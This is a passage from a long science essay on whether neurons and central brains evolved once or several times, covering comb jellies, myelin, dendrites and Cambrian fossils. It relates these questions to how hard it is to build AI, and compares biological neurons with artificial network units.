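The neuroscientist Leonid Moroz, of the University of Florida, is the best-known advocate of separate origins, and his argument rests largely on what comb-jelly nervous systems lack. Other animals send signals with small molecules such as serotonin, dopamine and acetylcholine, most of which comb jellies appear to lack. *Syncytial nets vs. chemical signaling* adds that comb jellies have many neuropeptides (short protein fragments that neurons release as signals) found in no other animals, along with their own sets of neural and synaptic genes. Their synapses also have an unusual three-part structure.

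Schultz and colleagues point out that comb jellies lack many genes that have neural functions in cnidarians and bilaterians. If comb jellies branched off first, the simplest explanation is that these genes arose after the split. But comb jellies could also have had the genes and lost them. Missing traits are generally ambiguous evidence, because a lineage that lost a trait looks the same today as one that never had it. And 600 million years is long enough for a shared nervous system to become almost unrecognisable in one or both lineages.

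Electron microscopy revealed the most striking difference. In the 1880s, Camillo Golgi held that neurons merge into one continuous web, while Santiago Ramón y Cajal held that they are separate cells. Microscopy eventually showed that Cajal was right. But in *Syncytial nerve net in a ctenophore*, Burkhardt, Colgren and colleagues (2023) found a nervous system that partly fits Golgi's description.

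The team examined a very young comb jelly, *Mnemiopsis leidyi*. They imaged it in thin layers under a microscope and reconstructed 5 neurons from the nerve net under the skin, 6 neurons from the jelly beneath, and 22 cells that probably sense touch, vibration or similar stimuli. All five nerve-net neurons shared one continuous outer membrane, and the team found no chemical or electrical synapses between them. They also injected one cell of a two-celled embryo with a dye that dissolves in membranes. Only half of the resulting animal's body glowed, but nerve-net cells glowed in both halves, as expected if the dye can spread along a shared membrane.

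The neurons of the comb jelly's net have fused with each other, but they use synapses to communicate with other cells. This result has been mistakenly turned into the claim, repeated by Scientific American, that comb jellies have no synapses. Burkhardt and colleagues themselves saw synapses from sensory cells onto the net, and from the net onto the cells whose beating hairs move the animal. *Revisiting nerve nets* (Jokura and Jékely, 2026) lists synapses from comb-jelly neurons onto muscles, light-producing cells and the sticky cells that catch prey. In the comb jelly *Beroë*, giant neurons at the lips form synapses with muscle and adhesive tissue, which lets the animal open its mouth rapidly when it attacks.

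The fused net is also weaker evidence for a separate origin than it first appears. Jokura and Jékely describe a small *Hydra*, a cnidarian, whose inner nerve net has 20 neurons and no conventional synapses. Its neurons touch their neighbours through interlocking protrusions, which probably pass current directly. Biologists have also reported a fused net in the cnidarian *Velella*, though nobody has confirmed it with an electron microscope. If cnidarians can lose synapses within a net, comb jellies could have lost them too, starting from ordinary neurons.

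*Syncytial nets vs. chemical signaling* favours separate origins on other grounds, but considers fusion more likely to be a later specialisation than an original trait. Burkhardt and colleagues studied only one species at one early stage of life, and they warn that older animals or other comb jellies may differ.

### The case for a single origin

The best evidence that comb-jelly neurons are related to ours comes from neuropeptides. In 2022 Hayakawa and colleagues searched for short peptides in sponges, cnidarians and comb jellies, and found that comb-jelly neurons store theirs in small packets, in the cell body and along the fibres, much as cnidarian and bilaterian neurons do. The peptides themselves are less alike, but the cells that release them in comb jellies and cnidarians use most of the genes that bilaterians use to finish, release and break down neuropeptides. The peptides also affect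 behaviour. Jokura and Jékely recount that adding one to the water makes the larvae of a comb jelly open their mouths, and adding another makes the whole body inflate.

So many shared genes are unlikely to be a coincidence. But the common ancestor could have had cells that released peptides without having neurons. Placozoans today have no neurons and coordinate their movements with the help of peptide-secreting cells. In 2023 Najle and colleagues measured which genes are active in individual placozoan cells and identified 14 types of peptide-secreting cell. These cells contain some of the machinery that neurons use to send signals at synapses, and they develop from precursor cells that resemble the precursors of neurons in other animals.

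Najle and colleagues did not find the same pattern of gene activity in sponges or comb jellies, which weakens the case that neurons evolved once from cells of this kind. Their results fit a history in which the genetic programme for neurons came together in the common ancestor of placozoans, cnidarians and bilaterians, after the comb jelly lineage had split off. The absence of this pattern in comb jellies is probably better evidence for two origins than the missing transmitters are, because it concerns how a cell becomes a neuron and not just which chemicals it uses afterwards. It is still an argument from absence, since comb jellies might have had the programme and altered it beyond recognition.

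### Parts that are older than neurons

Choanoflagellates have the ion channels and release machinery that neurons use, along with relatives of some of the proteins that hold animal synapses together. Sponges have secretory cells and, according to Schultz and colleagues, many of the molecules used on the sending side of a synapse. Those molecules could be left over from neurons that sponges lost, or cells could have used them for secretion before neurons evolved.

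Comb jellies inherited the same parts. The neurons in their fused net make 35 kinds of potassium channel, a voltage-gated calcium channel and two sodium channels that are less selective. Burkhardt and colleagues say that these numbers are similar to those in other animals' neurons, and that the cells may therefore be able to fire action potentials. So if neurons did evolve twice, each lineage only had to assemble them from existing parts, without inventing an ion channel or a way of releasing a chemical.

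If neurons evolved twice, the two origins were only partly independent, because both relied on the same inherited genes and cell features, much as the many origins of eyes all relied on inherited opsins. A second origin would therefore be further evidence about how easily neurons evolve once those genes and features exist, but not about how easily the genes and features themselves evolve.

The origin of neurons becomes harder to define the more the two lineages inherited from their common ancestor. Jokura and Jékely contrast two families of theory. In the "wiring first" theories, the earliest animals had sheets of cells that passed electrical signals to their neighbours, and some of those cells later specialised in conducting the signals. In the "chemical first" theories, cells coordinated the body by releasing molecules that drifted to any cell able to detect them, and only later grew fibres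 to deliver signals over a distance.

If chemical signalling came first, the common ancestor may have had a cell that sensed something, released peptides and perhaps had short projections. Biologists who call that cell a neuron will say that neurons evolved once and then diverged, while those who require long fibres and synapses may count two origins. How hard the step was depends less on the definition than on how much each lineage still had to evolve after the two separated.

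### What each history implies about difficulty

If comb-jelly neurons are homologous to ours and sponges branched off first, we have about the same evidence as before the dispute, which is one known origin of neurons. That is weak evidence about how hard neurons were to evolve, because a single known origin is nearly as likely if they were easy as if they were hard.

If neurons evolved only once and comb jellies were the first living lineage to branch off from other animals, the last common ancestor of all living animals would have had neurons. No living lineage would have branched off before neurons evolved, so living animals could not show how long the earliest animals lived without them. Sponges and placozoans would both have lost their neurons and survived without them for hundreds of millions of years, which would suggest that neurons are useful for some ways of life and dispensable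 for others.

In all of these histories, sponges have had many of the parts for about 600 million years and, as far as we know, have never evolved neurons, or never evolved them again if their ancestors lost them. This is weak evidence against the idea that neurons evolve almost automatically once the parts exist. It is weak because an animal that sits still and filters water has limited use for fast signals, and any sponge that began to evolve neurons would have to compete with animals that already had nerves.

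If neurons evolved twice, assembling them from existing parts was almost certainly not a hard step. Any extraordinary luck would have to have come earlier, in the evolution of the ion channels, the secretory machinery or the genome that controls them. A hard step there is less plausible, because most of those parts had uses in single cells long before there were nerves, and selection could have improved them gradually for those uses.

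Even if neurons evolved twice, one of the two kinds of nervous system might still be a dead end. Comb jellies have sense organs and hunt, and some biologists regard the cluster of sensory cells and neurons at one end of the body as a simple control centre, but no comb jelly has anything like the brain of an octopus or a crow. If their neurons arose separately, only one of the two kinds of nervous system is known to have led to large brains. Perhaps the comb-jelly kind can't be developed into a large brain, or perhaps drifting predators like these have never needed one.

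## What a neuron does as a device, and what engineers can leave out

However many times neurons evolved, they are an obstacle to AI only if they do something that artificial units can't. An artificial unit is very simple. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed curve. In symbols, its output is

h = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

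where the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is the constant and σ is the curve. A common curve turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. With inputs of 1 and 0.5, weights of 2 and −1, and a constant of −0.5, the output is 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.

Each stage of a neuron's work has a counterpart in this formula or in the hardware that runs it.

| Stage | In a neuron | In an artificial network |
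|---|---|---|
| Receiving | Synapses on the dendrites (branching input fibres) raise or lower the voltage | Each input times a positive or negative weight |
| Summing | Voltages from many synapses combine and fade within tens of milliseconds | Addition, sometimes with a stored total that fades |
| Firing | A spike starts if the voltage passes a threshold | The curve σ |
| Conducting | The spike travels down the axon | A wire, or a read from memory |
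| Releasing transmitter | A chemical crosses the gap to the next cell | Nothing separate, since the next unit simply multiplies the output by its own weight |

In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) simulated a very simplified neuron that adds up its inputs, lets the total fade, and fires at a threshold. Given the last 80 milliseconds of input from the neuron's 100 synapses, an artificial network with a single hidden unit predicted the spikes almost perfectly. Real neurons are harder to match because their dendrites do more than add up inputs. They also need elaborate machinery to conduct signals quickly, but that matters much less.

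### How fast a nerve fibre can carry a signal

A spike in one patch of membrane sends current down the inside of the fibre, which must charge the next patch before that patch can fire. The spike therefore travels slowly if the inside of the fibre has a high resistance or the membrane has a high capacitance, meaning it takes a lot of charge. Lord Kelvin described this kind of current flow mathematically in 1855, in a paper on the electric telegraph. The University of Hawaii's *Evolution of pre-myelinate rapid conduction* (2015) explains how physiologists later applied his equations to nerves.

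In a bare fibre of diameter d, the resistance of each millimetre is proportional to 1/d², because a thicker core gives the current more room. The capacitance of each millimetre is proportional to d, because there is more membrane to charge. The product of the two is therefore proportional to 1/d. Signal speed is proportional to one over the square root of that product, so it grows with √d, and a fibre four times as thick is only twice as fast. If an animal doubled in every dimension, its axons would be twice as long but only 1.4 times as fast, so signals would take about 40% longer to arrive.

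Many animals have a better solution, myelin. Supporting cells wrap the axon in many layers of fatty membrane, leaving small gaps called nodes. The wrapped stretches take up much less charge, so most of the current reaches the next node and triggers a new spike there. Hartline and Colman (2007), in *Rapid Conduction and the Evolution of Giant Axons and Myelinated Fibers*, explain that thicker axons also have more layers, which makes speed grow roughly in proportion to diameter. In fibres more than a few thousandths of a millimetre thick, myelin makes signals travel at least ten times faster. Much thinner fibres gain little, and according to Zalc (2016), myelin becomes worthwhile at a diameter of about one thousandth of a millimetre.

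A myelinated fibre 0.01 mm thick carries signals about ten times faster than a bare fibre of the same thickness. To match it, the bare fibre would have to be 10² = 100 times as thick, or 1 mm, with 10,000 times the cross-section. A nerve made of a thousand of the myelinated fibres could be about a third of a millimetre across, while one made of a thousand equally fast bare fibres would be more than 3 cm across. The gap widens at higher speeds. Doubling the thickness of the myelinated fibre doubles its speed, and the bare fibre would then have to be 4 mm thick to match it.

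In a mammal, a myelinated fibre of this size carries signals at roughly 60 metres per second. A copper cable carries them at about 200 million metres per second, more than three million times faster. The fastest nerve fibres known, in penaeid shrimps, conduct at just over 200 metres per second, which is still about a million times slower than the cable. Long, thin wires on a computer chip carry signals much more slowly than a cable because resistance and capacitance slow them too. Chip designers place amplifiers along these wires, for much the same reason that myelinated axons have nodes. The wires are still thousands of times faster than any nerve.

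### Giant axons and myelin evolved many times

Hartline and Colman call thicker axons "the easy solution", because resistance falls so quickly as a fibre widens. The University of Hawaii account points out that animals already have ways of growing an axon to a given width, so thicker axons were probably easy to evolve as well. Giant axons, several times thicker than an animal's other large axons, make tube worms withdraw into their tubes, squid jet away and crayfish flip their tails. Insects, fish and some jellyfish have them too. Their structure varies, and some in earthworms and crayfish are chains of many cells joined by electrical synapses. Sinauer Associates' textbook supplement *Box Extension 12.3* (2016) concludes from this variety that giant axons clearly evolved repeatedly.

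Myelin looks harder to evolve, but according to *Saltatory Conduction along Myelinated Axons Involves a Periaxonal Nanocircuit*, it probably evolved four times, in vertebrates (except lampreys and hagfish, which lack it), shrimps, small crustaceans called copepods, and segmented worms such as earthworms. Differences in how the sheath is built support separate origins. In vertebrates and earthworms, it is a continuous sheet of membrane that spirals around the axon. In shrimps the layers are separate rings, each closed by a seam, and in copepods the rings have no visible seams. Penaeid shrimps owe their record conduction speeds to a sheath that encloses a wide tube of salty fluid with a thin axon inside. The fluid conducts current so well that the whole tube works like a giant axon.

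The origins may not be completely independent, because vertebrates and some invertebrates share a family of genes related to a myelin protein. There was probably also a gradual route to myelin. Hartline and Colman say that sealing a single layer of membrane over random patches covering half an axon should make it conduct about 20% faster, so natural selection could have favoured even crude myelin. Castelfranco and Hartline (2016), in *Evolution of rapid nerve conduction*, describe later refinements in the number and sealing of layers and in the spacing of the nodes. However, nobody has found a living animal with an intermediate stage. Stiefel, Torben-Nielsen and Coggan (2013), in *Proposed evolutionary changes in the role of myelin*, suggest that myelin first helped by saving energy, and that speed became its main benefit when predators grew more dangerous. If so, a partial sheath could still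 have been useful.

Myelin evolved separately in shrimps and earthworms. Our existence doesn't depend on those origins, so they are good evidence that fast conduction was not hard to evolve once animals had nerves.

Myelin speeds up signals but leaves the learning rule unchanged, so it hardly matters for AI whether myelin was hard to evolve. Myelin is also not necessary for complex learning, since octopuses are capable of it and biologists have not found myelin in any mollusc. The timing of signals can matter to a computation, for instance if a neuron responds only to spikes that arrive together, but a programmer can include any delay as a number without building anything like an axon.

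### Why one neuron may need many artificial units

Dendrites are the more serious worry. A large neuron in the cortex, the outer layer of a mammal's brain, has thousands of synapses spread over its branches. Many of these synapses have NMDA receptors, which let current through only if transmitter has arrived and the voltage around them is already raised. Neighbouring synapses that are active together can therefore have a much bigger effect than the sum of their separate effects, and can even set off a local spike in one branch. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* describes simulations in which a human neuron could produce about 25 such spikes independently at once, compared with 14 in a rat neuron.

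The same review describes dendrites in human neurons that respond to either of two inputs but not to both together. A single artificial unit with an ordinary threshold can't do this, because if each input alone is enough to pass the threshold, both together will pass it by more. Three units can do it if one responds to either input, another responds only when both are active, and the third subtracts the second unit's output from the first's. The practical question is therefore how many units it takes to replace a neuron.

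Beniaguev and colleagues trained artificial networks to predict, for each millisecond, whether a simulated neuron would spike in response to random input. The simulation modeled a large neuron from a rat's cortex, with a realistic branching shape and 12 kinds of ion channel in each piece of dendrite. Ordinary fully connected networks failed. A convolutional network, which applies the same weights at each moment in time, succeeded with seven layers of 128 units. When the researchers removed the NMDA receptors from the simulation, one hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

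The published version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives the depth as five to eight layers. Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (2021) translated this into about 1,000 artificial neurons for one biological neuron, and reported that the imitation was 99% accurate. That figure comes from a score of 0.991, which is how often the network rates a spike as more likely in a random millisecond with a spike than in a random millisecond without one, not the share of spikes it predicted correctly.

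The figure of 1,000 is also a poor guide to how complex a neuron is. Beniaguev and colleagues call their measure an upper bound, because their training might have missed a much smaller network that does as well. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) describes smaller ones. Beniaguev's convolutional network had about 10 million adjustable numbers. An LSTM, a standard network with internal memory that dates from 1997, needed 266,000. Spieler and colleagues designed a unit whose memories fade at different rates, and it needed 53,000. A version that first added up neighbouring synapses, as a branch of a dendrite might, needed only about 8,000.

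The simulated neuron had 1,278 input channels, so 8,000 numbers is about six per input. An ordinary artificial unit has one per input, and the convolutional network had nearly 8,000 per input. Most of the apparent complexity came from using a network without memory to imitate a cell that has memory. Some complexity remained, because the predictions became much worse when Spieler and colleagues removed the hidden layer or reduced the number of memories below about ten.

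Other neurons are simpler. *Global and Multiplexed Dendritic Computations under In Vivo-like Conditions* reports 95% accuracy for a model of a cerebellar granule cell with a single layer that just adds up its inputs, and granule cells are the most numerous neurons in the human brain. But the models in all these studies imitated simulated neurons, because nobody can yet record all the inputs and outputs of a living one. The neuroscientist Grace Lindsay told Quanta Magazine that this only compares a model with a model. Real neurons could be more complex than any of the figures suggest.

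### More units, but not necessarily a new learning rule

If each neuron did need 1,000 units, a network meant to match a brain would have to be up to 1,000 times larger than a simple count of neurons suggests, which is about ten doublings of computing power. The extra computing could delay AI if AI has to match the brain neuron for neuron, but engineers wouldn't need a new discovery about learning.

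What a neuron computes is separate from how it learns. On Beniaguev and colleagues' account, experience changes only the synapses, which correspond to the first layer of the network that imitates the neuron, while the deeper layers represent the cell's fixed physics. A programmer could therefore replace each neuron with a fixed block of layers and train only its inputs. Simple learning rules can also work on complicated cells. In *Perceptron Learning and Classification in a Modeled Cortical Pyramidal Cell*, Moldwin and Segev (2020) applied the perceptron rule, one of the oldest in machine learning, to a simulated neuron with a full set of dendritic channels.

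The assumption that only synapses change may be wrong. Spieler and colleagues cite evidence that experience also alters other parts of neurons. If experience changes how strongly a branch affects the rest of the cell, learning also takes place in the deeper layers, and the cell has its own credit assignment problem. But backpropagation, the standard method for training artificial networks, adjusts many layers at once. *Going deeper with morphologically detailed neural networks by simulation-based gradient propagation* extends that approach to networks of neurons with realistic dendrites.

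The neuroscientist Idan Segev thinks AI would improve if engineers replaced each simple unit with a small deep network that behaves like a neuron. Anthony Zador, another neuroscientist, told Quanta Magazine that it was an open question whether this had any computational advantage. Wu, Zhao and colleagues have since tested a simple version of the idea in *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* (2026).

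Wu and colleagues compared networks with the same number of weights. An ordinary layer with 8 inputs and 8 units has 64 weights. So does a layer with 4 inputs and 4 units if each unit has 4 dendrites, because 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. In the second layer, each dendrite applies its own curve before the unit adds up the results. The researchers rebuilt a standard image-recognition network this way, with 4, 16 or 64 dendrites per unit. The new networks performed about as well as the original, or slightly better at most, as long as they had at least a quarter as many units. Removing 85% of the weights from all the networks didn't change the pattern.

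So dendrites gave little or no advantage in learning, but they reduced communication, because a layer with a quarter as many units passes on a quarter as many numbers. This could save a lot of energy, since fetching two numbers from a computer's memory can take about 64,000 times as much energy as adding them. Brains may have benefited in a similar way. Long axons take up space and use energy, and a brain needs fewer of them if its neurons do more work in their dendrites.

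The test was limited because the dendrites in these networks had no memory and no branches of their own. *Synaptic clustering emerges from learning and supports covariance discrimination* (2026) used dendrites that branch like a tree. On one task, networks with these dendrites beat ordinary networks with the same number of adjustable parameters, until the networks were large enough for performance to level off. A version without the branching did no better than the ordinary networks. Branching may therefore help with some problems, but one task is not much evidence, and because the advantage disappeared in larger networks, engineers can match it with more computing.

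### The argument that dendrites are necessary for learning

These comparisons could also overlook what dendrites are for. Backpropagation can adjust a weight using any number stored in the computer, while a synapse can use only what is physically nearby. Von Hünerbein, Benitez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* that dendrites are necessary for powerful learning under that restriction. They concede that showing that a neuron is equivalent to a deep network doesn't establish this. If anything, it suggests the opposite, since simple units can evidently do the same job.

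Their case is about the information available at a synapse. The oldest learning rules for neurons use only the activity of the two cells that the synapse connects, which limits what they can learn. Chemicals such as those that signal reward can add information, but they spread slowly and reach many synapses at once. A neuron with separate compartments can hold two fast signals of its own. In one model that von Hünerbein and colleagues review, the voltage in the dendrite serves as a prediction of how much the cell body will fire. Separate teaching synapses push the cell body towards the correct rate. The strength of each synapse on the dendrite then changes by

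ΔW ∝ (actual rate − predicted rate) × input rate

If the dendrite's voltage corresponds to 10 spikes a second and the teaching input pushes the cell body to 15, the active synapses on the dendrite grow stronger. They stop changing when the dendrite's prediction reaches 15. There is some evidence that the two compartments can differ this much, since dendrites in freely moving animals spike several times more often than cell bodies.

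This is a plausible account of why brains need dendrites, but it gives engineers little reason to worry. The formula is a version of the delta rule, a standard machine learning method that changes a weight in proportion to the error. The more elaborate models that von Hünerbein and colleagues favour carry out gradient descent, which means making small changes to the weights in whichever direction reduces the error. Engineers use backpropagation for the same purpose. If these models are right, dendrites let living tissue do something that computers already do by other means. Von Hünerbein and colleagues still expect a practical benefit, because a chip that learned from nearby signals would move less data and use less energy. Dendrites would be a bigger problem for AI if they made possible a rule that learns more than backpropagation does from the same experience, but the models in this review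 are mostly designed to match gradient descent rather than beat it.

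## How central brains arose, and whether they did so more than once

An animal's behaviour depends on how its neurons connect, and the largest change in those connections since the first nerve nets was centralisation. In a centralised nervous system, most neurons sit in clusters called ganglia or in cords that run along the body. The biggest cluster, usually near the eyes and mouth, is the brain. Animals differ in how centralised they are. A lobster has a brain with a chain of ganglia behind it, and an octopus has a large brain but keeps most of its neurons in its arms.

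As with neurons, the best evidence that brains were easy to evolve would be brains that evolved separately in other lineages.

### What a brain is good for

The most obvious benefit of a central brain is shorter wiring. Suppose an animal 10 cm long has 10,000 neurons, each connected to 100 others. If the neurons are scattered around the body and a typical connection is 3 cm long, the animal needs 30 km of fibre. If they are packed into a cluster 1 mm across, a typical connection is about half a millimetre long and the total falls to 500 metres. The cluster also needs fibres to and from the rest of the body, but 2,000 of those at 5 cm each add only 100 metres. Signals also arrive sooner. At one metre per second, a plausible speed for a thin, uninsulated fibre, a signal takes 30 milliseconds to travel 3 cm and half a millisecond to travel half a millimetre. These benefits don't apply to an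 animal whose neurons mostly signal to their neighbours and to nearby muscle, because a nerve net then needs less fibre than a central brain.

A brain also combines information from different senses. A crab that smells food on its left and sees a shadow there should behave differently from one that only smells food, and to do that it needs cells that receive both signals.

Finally, an animal can't approach and flee at once. Groups of neurons can select one action by suppressing each other. Suppose the input for approaching is 10 and the input for fleeing is 8, and each group's activity is its own input minus half of the other group's activity. The activities settle at 8 and 4, which raises the ratio between them from 1.25 to 2. If each group subtracts all of the other's activity, the weaker one falls to zero and the animal approaches. *Decision-making and action selection in insects* describes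 inhibition of this general kind as the key to successful models of choice.

### The case for one origin in bilaterians

The best evidence that bilaterians inherited their brains from a common ancestor comes from embryos. Before an embryo has any neurons, cells in different places switch on different genes, which influence what each region becomes. In *Gene expression mapping of the neuroectoderm across phyla*, Posnien, Hunnekuhl and Bucher (2023) compared the flour beetle with vertebrates at this stage and found that twelve genes had a similar arrangement at the front of the sheet of cells that produces the nervous system. They conclude that the region that becomes the front part of an insect's brain corresponds to the one that becomes our forebrain and midbrain. One of the proteins involved has changed so little that mice and flies can each use the other's version.

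A similar pattern runs across the width of the nerve cord. In flies, vertebrates and the marine worm *Platynereis*, the genes *nkx2.2*, *nkx6*, *pax6*, *pax3/7* and *msx* are active in overlapping strips, from the midline outwards. In the worm and in vertebrates, neurons that release serotonin form nearest the midline, and neurons that drive muscles form beside them. The strips are on the belly in flies and worms and on the back in vertebrates, which fits an old idea that one body plan is the other upside down.

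Some biologists go further and match particular parts of the brain. In *Profiling by image registration reveals common origin of Annelid mushroom bodies* (2010), Tomer, Denes and colleagues mapped which genes were active together in the same cells of the developing *Platynereis* brain. They compared its mushroom bodies, which process smells and combine sensory information, with the vertebrate pallium, the region that includes our cortex. Both develop in similar positions and produce similar types of neuron, so Tomer and colleagues think the common ancestor already had those types.

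*Deep homology of arthropod central complex and vertebrate basal ganglia* (Strausfeld and Hirth, 2013) makes the same kind of claim about the brain structures that choose actions. The central complex lies in the middle of an insect's brain, and the basal ganglia lie deep in ours. Both use inhibition and the chemical dopamine to hold back or release actions, and damage to either disturbs movement, memory, attention and sleep. These similarities in function are weaker evidence of common ancestry than they seem, because any circuit that chooses between actions probably needs inhibition. The shared genetic programme that builds the two structures is harder to explain as coincidence. *Ancestral regulatory mechanisms specify conserved midbrain circuitry in arthropods and vertebrates* (Bridi, Ludlow and colleagues) has since added to the genetic evidence by describing a network of genes that defines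 a boundary in the fly's brain.

A single origin of central brains would weaken one evolutionary argument that AI is feasible. Octopuses and crows evolved their intelligence separately, but this is evidence only against hard steps after their last common ancestor. If that ancestor was less primitive than Shulman and Bostrom assumed, and already had a centre for combining sensory information and another for choosing actions, then more of the brain's evolution happened before it, where this evidence does not apply.

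### Why shared genes need not mean a shared organ

The genes in these comparisons mark positions in the embryo, distinguishing front from back and the midline from the sides. A lineage can build many different structures at the same position. Cnidarians share much of the front-to-back system with bilaterians, yet most of them have no brain. An ancestor with only a nerve net could therefore have had all of these genes, and its descendants could have independently evolved concentrations of neurons at the front.

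Biologists call the result deep homology, meaning that separate lineages inherited the same genes or cell types and then independently evolved similar organs from them. Insect compound eyes and vertebrate eyes, for example, share genes but develop from different regions of the grid, according to Posnien and colleagues. Organs of smell show a similar mismatch. Posnien and colleagues therefore claim homology only for the embryonic regions, not for the finished brain structures. Tomer and colleagues also describe their result as deep homology, so it is compatible with a common ancestor that had the cell types but nothing we would recognise as a mushroom body or a cortex.

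Martín-Durán, Pang and colleagues (2017), in *Convergent evolution of bilaterian nerve cords*, tested how well the strips of gene activity predict where nerve cords form. Most earlier work had relied on flies, vertebrates and one worm, so they studied five other groups of bilaterians: xenacoelomorphs (simple marine worms), a rotifer, a ribbon worm, two brachiopods (shelled animals that look like clams) and *Owenia*, a distant relative of *Platynereis*. None had the full pattern along its nerve cords. The ribbon worm came closest, with three of the genes active in places that matched its cords. The brachiopod larvae had the strips in their skin, but mostly unconnected to any nerve cord. *Owenia* was the hardest to reconcile with the single-origin view, because its belly nerve cord was inherited from the same ancestor as that of *Platynereis*, yet the genes are active in a different arrangement.

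Two histories fit these results. The common ancestor may have had a single patterned nerve cord, which many lineages then lost or altered. Or it may have had no such cord, and vertebrates, arthropods and some worms evolved one separately by combining the same old sets of genes. Martín-Durán and colleagues prefer separate origins because that takes fewer changes. Counting changes has the same weakness here as it did for comb-jelly neurons, but the number of losses a single origin requires keeps growing. *Expression of NK cluster genes in the onychophoran Euperipatoides rowelli* reports that the genes are also unrelated to the nerve cords of velvet worms, which are close relatives of arthropods. Helm, Beckers and colleagues conclude in *Convergent evolution of the ladder-like ventral nerve cord in Annelida* that the textbook form of the cord evolved more than once even among the segmented worms.

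Brains and nerve cords need separate evidence, though, and people on each side of this argument tend to cite the end of the animal that supports their view. The genetic match is strong at the front of the body and patchy in the trunk. A reasonable guess is that the common ancestor of flies and humans had some concentration of neurons at the front and a looser arrangement behind it, which several lineages later condensed into cords.

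Xenacoelomorph worms suggest that brains might have evolved even later. One of them, *Xenoturbella*, has only a nerve net, while others have nerve cords and brain-like clusters of nerve cells. *Xenacoelomorph Neuropeptidomes Reveal a Major Expansion of Neuropeptide Systems* treats these central nervous systems as having evolved separately. If xenacoelomorphs branched off before all other bilaterians, the first bilaterian may have had no brain. But some researchers group them with starfish and acorn worms, in which case *Xenoturbella* more likely lost a brain that its ancestors had.

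There is much less doubt that large brains evolved separately. The octopus's relatives include clams and snails, which have a few modest ganglia, and ours include sea squirts and lancelets, which have very little brain. *Cephalopod Brains* lists the likely centres for controlling movement in several groups, including the basal lobes of octopuses and squid and the central complex of insects. It says that these could all derive from one region in a bilaterian ancestor, but that their homology is uncertain and each lineage specialised its own. Expanding whatever the ancestor had into a large brain was evidently not a hard step.

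### A possible brain in comb jellies

If bilaterians inherited their brains from a common ancestor, any second origin must lie outside the group. The best candidate is the aboral organ of comb jellies, a cluster of cells at the opposite end of the body from the mouth. It detects gravity, and probably light and pressure, and influences how the animal swims. *The 3D architecture of the ctenophore aboral organ* (Ferraioli, Digel and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs it from electron microscope images of young *Mnemiopsis*, the species in which Burkhardt's team found the fused nerve net. In a one-day-old animal, the organ had 890 cells of 17 types. The nerve net forms a much finer mesh around the organ than elsewhere and makes synapses onto some of the organ's cells. Other cells are full of packets that probably release chemicals into their surroundings, so the organ may use slow, diffuse signals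 as well as synapses.

Ferraioli and colleagues also looked for genes that help build the corresponding sense organ in the larvae of cnidarians and bilaterians. Several are missing from the comb jelly's genome, and others are active elsewhere, such as in the tentacle bases or the throat. Only one, *FoxJ1*, is active in the aboral organ, and it is also active in the comb rows that propel the animal. *FoxJ1* is older than animals and seems to help make cilia, the beating hairs abundant in both structures, so its activity in the aboral organ is weak evidence of shared ancestry. The researchers conclude that the organ probably evolved independently.

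That may be right, but the genetic evidence is weaker than it seems. *Owenia* and *Platynereis* inherited the same nerve cord but now pattern it differently, even though they diverged much more recently than comb jellies and humans did. Neither shared nor different genes settle whether two organs are homologous. The better argument against homology is that, unlike the larval organs of other animals, the comb jelly organ lasts for life, consists of unusual cells and connects to a fused nerve net.

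The count of 890 cells is misleading as evidence that the aboral organ is a brain. About 300 of them are ordinary lining cells, and most of the rest have cilia. The fine mesh around them belongs to just four nerve-net cell bodies. Ferraioli and colleagues also can't rule out that the mesh is fine only because the organ's cells are narrow. Nerve fibres that grow along the edges of other cells would form smaller loops where those cells are narrower.

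A companion study, *Neural connectome of the ctenophore statocyst* by Jokura, Jasek and colleagues, gives a better idea of what the neurons do. It maps the synapses in a five-day-old *Mnemiopsis*. The statocyst senses gravity with a small, heavy mass that rests on four bundles of cilia, called balancers. When the animal tilts, the mass presses harder on some balancers than on others, which changes the beating of the comb rows and turns the animal. Among 396 synapses, the team found none from the balancers to the nerve net, and none from the net to the cells known to carry signals towards the comb rows.

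Jokura and colleagues found three neurons, each with several nuclei. A large one makes synapses onto all four balancers, and two small ones each serve a pair. In high-speed video of upright animals, balancers that share a small neuron stopped beating at the same time, while balancers that don't share one stopped up to 2.16 seconds apart. All four started again almost simultaneously. The team inferred from the wiring and the timing that each small neuron may stop its own pair and the large one may restart all four, but the neurons' activity is still unknown. If they are right, the neurons coordinate the sense organ's balancers and do not relay its signals. They point out that larvae of *Platynereis* stop and restart their cilia with a similar circuit, which apparently evolved separately.

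In a University of Bergen statement, Ferraioli said that the organ is "definitely not like our brain" but that comb jellies use it as one. Pawel Burkhardt added that centralised nervous systems seem to have evolved more than once, though the companion study, which he co-wrote, describes comb jellies as lacking one. Both descriptions are defensible, because nobody has settled how many neurons a brain needs or how much it must combine signals. AZoLifeSciences' *3D Reconstructions Reveal Complex Sensory Organ in Ancient Comb Jellies* (2026) says that early nervous systems may have been more centralised than people assumed. This doesn't follow if the organ evolved within the comb-jelly lineage, because it could have appeared long after the first nervous systems.

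The organ is probably a second case of neurons gathering where the sense organs are. It would be stronger evidence about brains if it combined several senses and chose between actions, but nobody has yet shown that it does.

### Brains in Cambrian rocks

Fossils might show when brains evolved, but they can't show how many times. Nervous tissue is soft and fatty and usually rots within days, so the evidence comes from a few exceptional sites, especially in southern China. The Natural History Museum describes seven 517-million-year-old specimens of *Fuxianhuia*, an early relative of crabs and insects, in which thin films of carbon preserve a brain much like a modern lobster's. The University of Arizona's *525-million-year-old fossil defies textbook explanation for brain evolution* reports an older brain in *Cardiodictyon*, a wormlike animal with legs, less than 1.5 cm long.

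Some palaeontologists doubt that these stains are brains. As Berlin's Museum für Naturkunde recounts, Liu and colleagues argued in 2018 that bacteria growing inside a decaying carcass can leave films in much the same places. Nicholas Strausfeld, who worked on both animals, told Live Science that the brains in his fossils are symmetrical and contain visible bundles of nerve fibres, unlike the blobs Liu's team described. Another palaeontologist, Peter Van Roy, objected that the team had not examined the specimen in question. Even among good specimens, most show only the broad outline of a brain, according to the University of Cambridge.

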